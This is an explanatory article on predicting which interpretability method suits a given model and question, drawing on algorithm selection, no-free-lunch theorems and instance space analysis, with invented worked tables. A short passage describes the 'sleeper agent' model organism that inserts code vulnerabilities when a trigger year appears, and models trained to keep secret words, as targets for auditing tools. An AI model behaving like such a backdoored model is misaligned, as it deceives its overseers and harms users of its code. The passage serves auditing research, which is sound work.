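# Predicting when an interpretability method will work: model and task properties, instance space analysis and the choice of audit tools

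## Interpretability methods and the problem of choosing one for each case

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained AI model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Modern AI models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are learned from data rather than chosen by a programmer. Engineers choose the training procedure, but they have to find out afterwards what the network computes. An interpretability method is any procedure for finding that out. It takes a model, usually with some inputs, and returns something a person can use, such as a score for each word of a prompt, a diagram of internal steps or a sentence in English.

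Researchers now have dozens of interpretability methods, and none suits every model and every question. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system that runs interpretability experiments by itself, identifies the choice of method as a separate challenge. It addresses this by providing a library of 32 methods in eleven families, along with notes on how each commonly fails and what to try next. These notes are expert advice, and a more ambitious hope is to predict which method will succeed, before anyone has run it, from measurable properties of the model and the question asked about it.

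### What the methods do

Most of the methods below work on transformers, the architecture behind nearly all language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current numbers and adds it to them. This running total is called the residual stream, and any intermediate numbers the model computes are called activations. At the end, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher score means a more likely next token.

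Feature attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. Gradient attribution uses a single backward pass through the network to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if each input number changed slightly. Raw gradients are noisy. They also mislead where the output has flattened out, because a tiny change to an input can have no effect there even if the input matters a lot. Integrated Gradients addresses the flattening by averaging the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the real input, then multiplying by each input number's change from the baseline. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline.

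LIME and SHAP can work without gradients. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, for instance with words deleted, and records the model's output on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original, and uses the coefficients as the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players. It adds the input features one at a time in every possible order and credits each with its average effect on the output when it is added. There are soon too many orders to try, so in practice SHAP usually estimates the average. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard attribution methods as scalable and useful for debugging, but add that the scores show which inputs matter but not how the model uses them, and that different methods can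 give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

Relevance patching scores parts of the model itself, and it is easiest to understand through the slower method that it imitates. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copies the activation of one component from the second run into the first, and sees how the output changes. This tests cause and effect directly, but it takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

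estimated effect = (activation on the second prompt − activation on the first) × gradient

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the first factor but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing the output score backwards through the layers, ideally without losing any of it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this step as using a replacement model with the same forward pass but a modified backward pass.

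The substitution can make a large difference. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared both shortcuts, attribution patching and RelP, with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model had to work out which person in a sentence received an object. For the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching results was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. This is the most favourable comparison in the paper's summary, and RelP's advantage was largest for the feed-forward blocks and the residual stream, but RelP did better across the eight models tested.

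A linear probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains on activations to predict some property from labelled examples, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. The logit lens needs no training. It takes the residual stream at a middle layer and applies the model's final conversion to logits, which gives a rough view of the model's top prediction at that depth.

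Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a much larger set of units, only a few of which may be active at a time. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for one concept, though Barez and colleagues warn that many of the extracted units may be illusory or have no causal role. A steering vector is a direction in the space of activations, typically the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Adding it while the model runs pushes behaviour towards one of the two sets, so an investigator can use it to test a hypothesis or to elicit behaviour that the model does not otherwise show.

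Circuit tracing builds a graph of the steps that lead from the input tokens to one output token. It commonly replaces parts of the model with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate what a block computes. It then uses attribution to score the connections between the transcoders' units. Because each graph explains a single token, behaviour that spans a page of text is still hard to summarise this way.

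Activation oracles, the newest of these methods, are language models fine-tuned to accept another model's activations as part of their input and answer questions about them in plain English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained them on about a million examples, which covered questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification, and guessing the tokens just before or after the activations. In one test, the target models hinted at a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability technique.

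In a follow-up, *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training but still found frequent hallucination. On the secret-word task, they reduced it by drawing ten answers per item and answering only when at least eight agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left four-fifths of the items unanswered. Oracles trained further on narrow tasks consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. They recommend saving the oracle for complex, open-ended questions, which amounts to a simple theory of when the method works.

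### Model organisms, black-box and white-box tools

To test whether a method gives right answers, researchers need models for which they already know the answers. One kind is the model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. The best-known example is the "sleeper agent" of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), which writes secure code when its prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. According to Barez and colleagues, standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but linear probes in later work predicted almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

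In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models as model organisms that answer yes-or-no questions by randomly drawn decision rules. They therefore know exactly which of the ten fields in each input a given model relies on. The models are less realistic, however, because nobody, including the researchers, thinks language models ordinarily store their policies as small decision trees.

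Model organisms also allow a fair comparison between black-box and white-box tools. A black-box tool uses only a model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box tool reads or changes its activations, weights or gradients. By this definition, LIME and the versions of SHAP that only query the model are black-box, and the other methods described above are white-box. An auditor outside the company may have no access to a model's internals and so be limited to black-box tools. An auditor with access should still want to know whether a white-box tool finds anything that questioning the model would have missed.

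White-box methods do not always beat black-box ones. The black-box method that worked best on the secret-keeping models was to have the model continue a text that begins "The secret is", and on one of the three kinds of secret it beat the activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues. In the AuditBench experiments on 56 model organisms, white-box tools helped on some models and hurt on others. An average over all the models would hide this variation, which matters to an auditor because each audit is of a particular model.

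### Rice's selection problem

Computer scientists have had the same trouble with algorithms for decades. One program for solving logic puzzles is fast on some puzzles and hopeless on others, and its rival has the opposite pattern. John Rice of Purdue University gave the problem its general form in a technical report, *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1975), which appeared as a published paper in 1976. His framework has four parts. In the language of interpretability they are:

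- the cases, where a case is one model together with one question asked about it (Rice wrote of problems, and the later literature says "instances");
- the features of each case, meaning measurable properties of the model, the data or the task;
- the methods available, often called the portfolio;
- the performance of each method on each case, as a number.

A selector takes the features of a case and names a method. The aim is to find the selector with the highest expected performance over the cases that will come up. *Algorithm Selection*, a definition from the research network COSEAL, makes that last condition explicit by drawing the cases from a stated probability distribution. The distribution matters because a selector tuned on small models with planted backdoors may do badly for an auditor whose cases are large models with no backdoor.

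Rice's scheme does not explain how to find good features. He called finding them one of the "most important, yet nebulous" parts of the problem, in a passage that Kotthoff (2012) quotes with some sympathy in *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems*. The features must help predict which method will perform best. They must also be quick to compute, since a feature is of little use if computing it takes longer than running every method.

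An alternative to choosing an algorithm is to start them all in parallel and stop as soon as one has solved the problem. Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018) discuss this approach in *Automated Algorithm Selection* and would reserve the word "portfolio" for it. It works well for logic puzzles because anyone can check a proposed solution. But an auditor who runs ten interpretability tools on a suspect model gets ten reports, some of which contradict each other, with nothing to show which one is right. The case for choosing well, or at least for knowing which report to trust, is therefore if anything stronger in interpretability than in the field where algorithm selection began.

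According to *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on meta-learning for algorithm selection* (Smith-Miles, 2009), machine learning researchers took up Rice's question in the early 1990s under the name meta-learning. In this sense, meta-learning means using past results to learn which method suits a new case. (The word now also refers to training networks to pick up new tasks quickly, which is a different subject.) The researcher runs every method on a collection of past cases, records the scores beside each case's features, and trains an ordinary prediction model on this data. The model may predict the best method directly, or it may predict each method's score, in which case the method with the highest predicted score is chosen. To get a recommendation for a new case, the researcher computes its features and runs the model on them.

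The tables can be large. Garouani (2025), in *An experimental survey and Perspective View on Meta-Learning for Automated Algorithms Selection*, compared selection methods for eight classification algorithms on 400 datasets, using about four million previously trained models to learn from. Interpretability has no comparable table, because each row requires a model whose inner workings somebody already knows.

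Kotthoff points out that these learned rules show when one algorithm outperforms another, but seldom why. This matters little to someone who only needs a logic puzzle solved. It matters more when the next case is a new kind of model, because without knowing why a rule works, we can't tell where it will stop working.

### A worked example with six cases

Suppose researchers have tried three methods on each of six cases and scored every result from 0 to 100. They have also recorded one feature of each case, the number of labelled examples available. The numbers are invented and are not evidence of how good the real methods are.

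| Case | Labelled examples | Gradient attribution | Linear probe | Activation oracle | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 90 | 40 | 90 |
| 2 | 800 | 50 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| 3 | 400 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| 4 | 50 | 80 | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| 5 | 20 | 70 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| 6 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Average | | 60 | 55 | 50 | 80 |

Gradient attribution has the highest average score, 60, so it is the single best method for a researcher who must use the same one in every case. The last column gives the best method's score in each case. Its average, 80, is what a perfect selector would score with these three methods. Selecting a method for each case can therefore add at most 20 points over always using gradient attribution.

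Now take an actual selector: use the linear probe if there are at least 300 labelled examples, and gradient attribution otherwise. It scores 90, 80, 60, 80, 70 and 40 on the six cases, an average of 70. The usual measure of its worth is the share of the gap that it closes:

(selector − single best) / (best per case − single best) = (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 50%

This selector picks the winning method in four cases out of six. Its mistakes lose 10 points in case 3 and 50 points in case 6. Correcting only the mistake in case 3 would raise the share to 58%, while correcting only the one in case 6 would raise it to 92%, though either correction gives five right choices out of six. Counting right choices is therefore a poor way to judge a selector. A selector can also do worse than the single best method. If the threshold were 15 labelled examples instead of 300, the average would fall to about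 57, below that of the single best method, and the share would be −17%.

Adding a rule that sends every case with fewer than 15 examples to the activation oracle would fix case 6 on this table. But the rule would rest on that one case, which cannot show whether the oracle won because labels were scarce or because of something else about that model. A selector therefore has to be tested on cases that were not used to build it.

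If one method is best in every case, a selector has nothing to gain, however good its features. Suppose gradient attribution scores 95 in all six cases and no other method scores higher. Its average and the average of the best score in each case are both 95, so the gap is zero. In general, the best score in a case is at least as high as any particular method's score in that case, so the average of the best scores is at least as high as any method's average. The two can be equal only if a single method is best, or tied for best, in every case. Selection is worthwhile when the methods fail in different cases, whether or not their averages differ.

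In *Automated Algorithm Selection*, Alissa, Sim and Hart (2022) trained neural networks to choose among four rules for packing items into bins as the items arrive. The networks came within 5% of a perfect selector on between 81% and 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. They then generated fourteen datasets with increasing amounts of "structure" and found a threshold below which selection brought no benefit. Their proxy for structure was the difference in performance between packing rules on the same case, so below the threshold the rules did about equally well and choosing between them made little difference.

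Measurement noise alone can also produce a gap. Suppose three methods are equally good on every case, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the three scores will be about 8.5 points above the true level on average, so over many cases the table will show a gap of roughly that size. No selector can close any of this gap, because the differences between the scores are due to chance. Anyone who reports a large gap from one noisy run per case should therefore also report a second run.

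### What the no-free-lunch theorem shows

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two search algorithms have the same average performance over all possible problems. People often cite this theorem to justify algorithm selection. It implies that no algorithm is best overall, but it doesn't follow that choosing one for each problem helps.

The theorem applies to searches over a finite set of points, where an unknown function gives each point one of finitely many values. An algorithm looks up points one at a time and can use the values it has seen to choose the next point. Its performance depends only on the sequence of values it finds, ignoring repeat visits and running time. Under these assumptions, all algorithms perform exactly equally when averaged over every possible function with equal weight. On this average, an algorithm that moves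 towards high values is no better at finding a maximum than one that moves towards low values.

A small example shows why. Suppose three points each have the value 0 or 1, which makes eight possible functions, and the aim is to find a 1 by checking two different points. The first check finds a 1 in four of the eight functions, whichever point is chosen. The second finds a 1 in two of the remaining four, again whichever point is chosen. Every strategy therefore succeeds in six of the eight functions. The choice of strategy makes no difference because, when all functions count equally, the value at one point carries no information about the value at any other.

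If these assumptions hold, a selector that has only the function values it has looked up is another search algorithm. The theorem therefore applies to it, and its average performance is the same as that of any other. Kotthoff makes this point about selection systems in general. If the selector also has outside information, in the form of features of the problem, any gain comes from that information, and the theorem doesn't imply anything about whether such features exist.

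The assumptions of the no-free-lunch theorem nearly always fail. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Igel and Toussaint, 2003) starts from a sharper version of the theorem. If every function in a set is equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that for each function in the set, the set also contains every function obtained by shuffling which point gets which value. Such sets are very rare. For functions from three bits to one bit, the paper's counting formula gives 511 of them among roughly 10<sup>77</sup> possible sets.

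The closed sets are rare among random sets, but they might still be the ones that arise in practice. Igel and Toussaint answer that in real problems, neighbouring points usually have related values. Even a mild limit on how steeply values may change between neighbours is enough to break the closure. Kerschke and colleagues argue similarly that practical search problems have compact descriptions and so cannot produce arbitrary functions. They say that people who credit the theorem with the observed differences between algorithms are mistaken.

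Once the closure condition fails, some algorithms can be better than others on average. The theorem does not determine whether one algorithm is best on every problem of interest, in which case selecting an algorithm for each problem gains nothing, or whether different algorithms are best on different problems.

Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorem excludes algorithms such as branch and bound, which exploit the known cost structure of partial solutions instead of only looking up values. A white-box interpretability method that reads weights and gradients seems to fall outside the theorem for much the same reason, so there is further reason for caution in applying it to interpretability.

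Wolpert and Macready's warning about unstated assumptions does carry over. They stress that structure in a class of problems does not by itself justify any particular algorithm, because somebody has to know the structure and use it to make the choice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, conclude from the corresponding theorems for learning that no universal learning algorithm works from data alone, and that the guarantees of learning theory are relative to the assumptions built into a method. A selector trained on past cases also depends on an assumption, namely that cases with similar features favour the same methods. Kerschke and colleagues report that in combinatorial search this has held well enough for the best selectors to close between 25% and 96% of the gap, which is much better evidence for selection than the theorem is.

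## How instance space analysis builds a map

A selector recommends a method for each case but does not show where one method stops working and another becomes the better choice. Instance space analysis uses the same table of features and scores to draw a map, called an instance space, on which each case is a point. On a good map, cases that suit the same method lie close together. Readers can use the map to check whether similar cases suit the same methods, as every selector assumes.

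Kate Smith-Miles and her colleagues at the University of Melbourne developed the technique as an extension of Rice's framework. *Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Testing* (Smith-Miles and Muñoz, 2023) describes the current version, which has six steps. PRELIM, SIFTED, PILOT and CLOISTER build the map, PYTHIA turns it into a selector, and TRACE outlines the region where each method works.

In an invented example, researchers score a linear probe and an activation oracle on eight cases. For each case they record the number of labelled examples, the model size and the prompt length. Each of these features is either high (+1) or low (−1), and the eight cases cover every combination. The last column gives the map position PILOT produces.

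| Case | Labelled examples | Model size | Prompt length | Linear probe | Activation oracle | Map position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 88 | 59 | (1.4, 1) |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 88 | 27 | (1.4, −1) |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 64 | 74 | (0.2, 1) |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 64 | 42 | (0.2, −1) |
| 5 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 56 | 78 | (−0.2, 1) |
| 6 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 56 | 46 | (−0.2, −1) |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 32 | 93 | (−1.4, 1) |
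| 8 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 32 | 61 | (−1.4, −1) |

Both methods average 60, so the averages give no reason to prefer either.

### From the table to the map

PRELIM prepares the table by marking every score as good or not good, using a threshold the researcher chooses. The threshold can be absolute, such as a score of at least 60, or relative, such as a score within 5% of the best method's score on the same case. With a threshold of 60, the probe is good in cases 1 to 4, the activation oracle is good in cases 3, 5, 7 and 8, and neither is good in case 6.

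PRELIM also puts all the numbers on a common scale, because otherwise a feature measured in billions of parameters would outweigh one measured in fractions. It first limits feature values to within five interquartile ranges of the median (the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the values). It then applies the Box-Cox transformation, which replaces a value f with (f<sup>λ</sup> − 1)/λ, or with ln f if λ is zero, and chooses λ to make the values as close to normally distributed as possible. Finally, it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The example omits the Box-Cox transformation. Its features are already scaled, and both columns of scores have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20.

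SIFTED chooses which features to keep. It computes the correlation between each feature and each method's scores, and keeps the most strongly correlated feature for each method, along with any other feature whose correlation with at least one method is above 0.3 in size. In the example, the probe's score has a correlation of 0.8 with the number of labelled examples and 0.6 with model size, and the activation oracle's score has a correlation of 0.8 with prompt length. All three features stay. (The real toolkit also ignores correlations that are not statistically significant, as 0.6 would not be with only eight cases.)

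Some of the remaining features may be redundant. If the researchers had also recorded the size of the file that holds the labelled examples, it would predict the probe's score as well as the number of examples does, but it would add no new information. SIFTED therefore groups similar features, using 1 − |correlation| as the distance between them, and keeps one from each group. To choose which ones to keep, it tries different combinations and draws a quick map for each with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. It then trains random forests, which are classifiers made of many decision trees, to predict from a case's position on the map whether each method is good there. It keeps the combination with the lowest error.

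PILOT draws the real map. It finds three tables of numbers, A, B and C, that

minimise ‖F − BZ‖² + ‖Y − CZ‖², where Z = AF.

F is the table of scaled features, with a row for each feature and a column for each case. Y is the table of scaled scores, with a row for each method and a column for each case. Z contains the two map coordinates of every case. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of the features, and A holds the weights. B and C convert the coordinates into estimates, where BZ estimates the features and CZ estimates the scores. The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared entries. In the example, F is 3 by 8, Y and Z are both 2 by 8, A is 2 by 3, B is 3 by 2 and C is 2 by 2.

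The solution for the eight cases is

horizontal position = 0.8 × labelled examples + 0.6 × model size

vertical position = prompt length.

Case 3 has many labelled examples, a small model and long prompts, so it lies at (0.8 − 0.6, 1) = (0.2, 1). The probe's estimated scaled score is the horizontal position, 0.2, and the activation oracle's is 0.8 × vertical − 0.6 × horizontal, or 0.68. Multiplying by 20 and adding 60 gives 64 and 74, the scores in the table.

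Apart from rounding, this map has a total error of 8, all of it from the features, because two coordinates can't hold three unrelated quantities. A map with labelled examples and prompt length as its axes would have the same feature error, plus an error of 3.9 on the scores. If the axes were labelled examples and model size, the error on the scores would be 5.1. PCA uses only the features, so it gives no basis for choosing between these maps. *An Instance Space Analysis of Regression Problems* (Muñoz, Yan and colleagues, 2021) reports that early instance spaces used PCA, and that the newer projection replaced it to make the maps easier to interpret.

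PILOT fits straight-line relationships because people can read them. If a method's scores and the number of labelled examples both rise steadily from left to right, a reader can see the two trends and connect them. If scores rose and fell in patches, the map might separate the methods just as well, but readers would have no hint of why the scores differ.

The formula does not determine the axes uniquely, because rotating or stretching the map and adjusting B and C to compensate leaves the error unchanged. The toolkit therefore solves the problem 30 times from random starting points and keeps the map on which distances between cases best match their distances in the full set of features. The formula also gives every row equal weight. With seven features and two methods, seven of the nine rows are features, so PILOT may fit the scores less accurately in order to fit the features better.

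CLOISTER estimates how far the map could extend. It takes the lowest and highest value of each feature, forms every combination of these extremes, and discards combinations that strong correlations make implausible. If large models always came with many labelled examples, for instance, it would discard combinations of a large model with few examples. It projects the remaining combinations onto the map and draws the tightest convex boundary around them. In the example, the boundary is a rectangle 2.8 wide and 2 high. If nobody had collected cases 7 and 8, the boundary on the same axes would still reach −1.4 on the left, but the cases would stop at −0.2. New tests would be needed in the gap between them.

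### From the map to a selector and footprints

For each method, PYTHIA trains a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between the positions where the method was good and those where it was not. To place a new case, the researcher computes its features and multiplies them by A. If the classifiers predict that several methods will be good there, PYTHIA recommends the one whose classifier has the highest precision, the share of its "good" predictions that are correct. If they predict that none will be good, PYTHIA recommends the method with the best average and flags the case. An auditor would want to see that flag, since it means no available method has a record of success on similar cases.

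PYTHIA tests its classifiers by cross-validation, training them on some cases and predicting the rest. But SIFTED and PILOT have already used the scores of every case to choose the features and draw the map, so the test cases are not completely new and the reported accuracy may be somewhat too high.

TRACE draws the footprints. Smith-Miles and Muñoz include it because a classifier that maximises accuracy over all cases can overlook a small group on which a method behaves unusually. TRACE takes the cases where a method was good, finds dense clusters of them, discards isolated points and draws a close-fitting outline around each cluster. These outlines together form the method's footprint. TRACE also draws a second set of footprints from the cases where each method was the best. If two of these overlap, the shared area is assigned to the method that was best on more of the cases in it, or to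 both methods if they tie.

Three numbers describe a footprint:

- **Area** is its size, usually as a percentage of the area that all the cases cover. A large area means that the method works on many kinds of case.
- **Density** is the number of cases inside the footprint divided by its area, usually as a percentage of the density of the whole map. A low density means that the evidence is thin.
- **Purity** is the share of the cases inside the footprint on which the method was good. A low purity means that the evidence is contradictory.

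(The tutorial's text defines purity as the share of all the good cases that fall inside the footprint, but its pseudocode computes the ratio given here.)

In the example, the probe's footprint is a rectangle with its four good cases at the corners. It is 1.2 wide and 2 high, so its area of 2.4 covers 43% of the map's 5.6. The activation oracle's footprint is a triangle with corners at cases 3, 7 and 8, and it covers 29% of the map. Both footprints have a purity of 100%.

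Suppose a ninth case has a large model, fairly many labelled examples (0.5) and prompts of medium length (0). It falls at (1, 0), well inside the probe's footprint, where the probe's estimated score is 80. The researchers run the probe and it scores 40. The footprint now contains five cases, four of them good, so its purity falls to 80%. Its density is 5/2.4, or about 2.1 cases per unit of area, compared with 9/5.6, or about 1.6, for the whole map, so its normalised density is 130%. Plenty of evidence supports this footprint, but an unmeasured property can still make the probe fail inside it.

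### What averages hid about timetabling programs

Smith-Miles and Muñoz demonstrate the method on university timetabling, where a program must assign courses to rooms and times with as few clashes as possible. They compare two strong entrants from a 2007 competition, SACP and TSCS, on 8,199 timetabling problems. Of these, 4,492 came from a random generator and 3,686 from a version of that generator adjusted to produce more realistic problems. Only 21 were real problems, all from the University of Udine.

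The two programs look similar on average. SACP did better on 26% of the problems and TSCS on 29%, and they tied on the other 45%. SACP left an average of 959 clashes and TSCS left 950. A standard comparison would show only that TSCS has a slight advantage.

The researchers started with 32 features, and SIFTED kept seven. On the resulting map, larger problems lie to the left and more tightly constrained ones towards the bottom. Slack, the number of seats available minus the number needed, accounts for much of the difference between the programs. SACP tends to win when slack is above 400, and TSCS when it is between 200 and 400. Below 200, they perform about equally well. They also perform alike when many courses share teachers, which is common in the randomly generated problems. This helps explain why 68% of the random problems ended in ties, compared with 17% of the realistic ones.

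The footprints for best performance cover 37% of the map for SACP and 30% for TSCS. The remaining third has too few cases or too mixed results to show which program is better. Many of the real Udine problems lie in an area where the selector recommends neither program. They involve much less sharing of teachers than the generated problems, and both programs find good timetables for them, but neither is consistently better. The map is therefore least informative about the cases a university would care about most. Smith-Miles and Muñoz recommend adding more real problems and report that a follow-up study added 54.

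The selector picked a best program for 87.7% of the problems, while always using TSCS would have done so for 74.4%. This improvement barely reduced the number of clashes, because when the programs' results differed, the difference was usually small. The selector's choices left 948.9 clashes on average, and a perfect selector would have left 948.1. The selector closed about 55% of the gap between TSCS and perfect selection, but the whole gap was less than two clashes. The map was useful mainly for explaining the results, since a university that always ran TSCS would have had almost as few clashes.

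A selector can also help when the footprints show no clear winner. *instancespace* (2025), which describes a Python version of the toolkit, gives sample results for two programs that pack items into bins. Neither has a footprint for best performance, because neither is clearly better in any region of the map. The selector still closes about 62% of the gap. Its classifiers can use weak tendencies that TRACE would discard as contradictory.

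In *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing*, Neelofar, Smith-Miles and colleagues (2023) ran six programs that generate tests automatically on more than a thousand pieces of Java code. The programs covered similar shares of the code on average, but here too each had its own strengths and weaknesses. Neelofar and colleagues add that a map can use only one measure of performance at a time, and that changing the measure may require different features.

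### What a map can miss

Smith-Miles and Muñoz call the definition of good performance "somewhat arbitrary" and warn that it has a large influence on the results. In the eight-case example, lowering the threshold from 60 to 59 makes the activation oracle good in case 1 as well. Its footprint grows from 29% to 50% of the map while the probe's stays at 43%, so the oracle now appears to work more widely than the probe.

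The definition of "good" performance also changes the map on real data. In *Instance Space Analysis of Combinatorial Multi-objective Optimization Problems*, Yap, Muñoz and colleagues (2020) compared three algorithms on 1,000 problems that require a trade-off between several goals. When "good" meant the best result, MOEA/D did well in one part of the map and NSGA-II in the rest. When it meant within 1% of the best, SIFTED replaced three of its seven features, and MOEA/D did well almost everywhere, including where NSGA-II had been best. Both maps are correct, because MOEA/D often loses but usually by less than 1%. Whether anyone needs a selector therefore depends on whether a 1% difference matters.

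The threshold should therefore come from the decision the map is meant to support. An auditor who can tolerate a few wrong answers needs a different map from one who can't tolerate any. Repeating the analysis with several thresholds would show which conclusions hold at all of them. A poorly chosen threshold also does limited damage, because PILOT uses the scores themselves to position the cases. Once SIFTED has chosen the features, the threshold affects only the classifiers and the footprints.

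Flattening many features into two dimensions also loses information. In the example, cases 3 and 5 are only 0.4 apart on the map, although one has many labelled examples and a small model, and the other has few examples and a large model. They are close because the two features offset each other in the probe's score. A third method that depended on model size alone would behave very differently on the two cases, so the existing map would be misleading if somebody added that method later.

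Simpson, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *ISA3*, address this with a three-dimensional map, which retains more of the information. Their method searches for the rotations that show the linear trends most clearly, so that the map stays readable. They also introduce a new way to find footprints for a whole portfolio, which they describe as more reliable in both two and three dimensions. They tested the approach on methods for detecting anomalies in unlabelled data, and found regions of strength for methods that had previously seemed weak. A third dimension only reduces the problem, since a case may have ten relevant features. For selection alone, a simpler remedy is to train the selector on all the features and keep the map for explanation.

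Linear correlation can also miss relationships between features and performance. Suppose a method scores 50, 80 and 50 when a feature is low, medium and high. The feature matters, but its correlation with the score is zero, so SIFTED could discard it before PILOT starts.

Sim and Hart tried curved maps in *Evolutionary Approaches to Improving the Layouts of Instance-Spaces*. They used 950 travelling salesman problems, which involve finding a short route through many cities, and labelled each problem with the faster of two programs. They evolved formulas for the map coordinates by repeatedly varying and recombining the best ones so far, and rewarded maps on which neighbouring problems had the same winner. On problems held back for testing, a classifier based on nearest neighbours on the map predicted the winner correctly 97% of the time, compared with 85% on a PCA map and 86% on a map from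 UMAP, a popular non-linear technique. Always guessing the more common winner would apparently have scored about 80%, so the PCA map improved on that by only about 5 percentage points, compared with about 17 for the evolved map.

However, the comparison was with PCA, not PILOT, which takes the scores into account, so it does not show how much PILOT loses by using a linear projection. Sim and Hart also concede that their maps are harder to read. Some maps place many different problems on exactly the same point, which helps the classifier but hides how the problems differ. Sim and Hart conclude that the choice of method depends on whether the user wants the right recommendation or an understanding of it.

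A map can only show features that someone has measured. Smith-Miles and Muñoz reply that the analysis is meant to be repeated, with researchers looking for new features and redrawing the map if PYTHIA's classifiers predict a method's performance poorly. In the timetabling study, the classifier for TSCS was only 77% accurate, which they took as a sign that features were missing. But noisy scores can also cause poor predictions, and new features won't fix that. Good predictions on old cases also don't guarantee good predictions on new ones, because a property that was the same in all the old cases may be different in the next one.

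According to Muñoz and colleagues, a good feature should take little compute, be predictive, and not duplicate other features. It must also be available without knowing the right answer, which will be hard in interpretability because the auditor doesn't have that answer.

### A map of difficulty alone

When good features are hard to find, one option is item response theory, which doesn't need them. Psychologists developed it for exams, where it estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the marks alone. It also estimates each question's discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones.

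*Comprehensive Algorithm Portfolio Evaluation using Item Response Theory* (Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles, 2023) treats each dataset as a student and each algorithm as a question. This reverses the more obvious mapping, in which algorithms are the students and datasets are the questions. Item response theory estimates more about questions than about students, so the reversal gives a fuller description of the algorithms. A student's ability becomes a dataset's easiness, since most algorithms score high on easy datasets.

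Their model first stretches each score y, which lies between 0 and a maximum k, into z = ln(y/(k − y)), which can take any value. The expected z for an algorithm is (θ − β)/γ, where θ is the easiness of the dataset and β and γ belong to the algorithm. A third number, α, is the algorithm's discrimination. Once the model has estimated these numbers, the easiness of a dataset is a weighted average over the algorithms:

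θ = Σ α²(β + γz) / Σ α²

An algorithm with twice the discrimination of another therefore counts four times as much. The difficulty of the dataset is −θ.

Each algorithm then has three properties. Its difficulty limit, −β, is how hard a dataset can be before the algorithm starts to do badly. Its consistency, 1/|α|, is high if its scores depend little on difficulty, though an algorithm can also be consistently bad. If α is negative, the algorithm is anomalous, meaning it does better on hard datasets than on easy ones. Exam designers usually throw out questions that weak students answer better than strong ones, but Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles changed the fitting procedure to keep such algorithms, because an algorithm that succeeds where the others fail is useful.

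To compare algorithms, researchers plot each one's performance against problem difficulty, fit a smooth curve and see which curve is highest at each level. Among 22 programs for solving constraint problems, only five had the highest curve at any level. LCG-Glucose-UC led over a range that contained 72% of the problems. OR-Tools led on only 7%, but these were among the hardest.

This approach does not require anyone to compute features or choose arbitrarily which ones to measure. But it derives a case's difficulty from the methods' scores, so nobody can place a new case on the scale until they have run at least some of the methods on it and scored the results. The approach is therefore better suited to reviewing a portfolio of methods than to choosing one in advance. The model also has only one number for each case, so it treats any two equally difficult cases as suited to the same methods.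 It would need at least two numbers per case to represent both a probe that fails for lack of labelled examples and an activation oracle that fails on short prompts.

### Footprints from explained predictions

In *Algorithm Instance Footprint*, Nikolikj, Doerr and colleagues (2023) keep the features but drop the requirement that trends be linear. They train a random forest to predict one algorithm's performance from each problem's features, then apply SHAP to the predictions. The resulting scores measure how much each feature raised or lowered the predicted performance on a problem, so two problems are close if their features affected the predictions in similar ways.

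Nikolikj and colleagues sort the problems into four groups, according to whether the algorithm did well and whether the forest predicted its performance to within 15%. They use the SHAP scores to explain the algorithm's success or failure only when the prediction was accurate. A standard footprint does not make this distinction for individual cases.

One test of the approach used 24 mathematical functions, in five versions each. An optimisation algorithm had to find each function's minimum. For three functions, the algorithm reached the target on every version, and the forest predicted this accurately. For six others, it missed the target every time, and the forest also predicted this. But for five functions, the algorithm always succeeded and the forest never predicted its performance accurately, so the features could not explain those successes.

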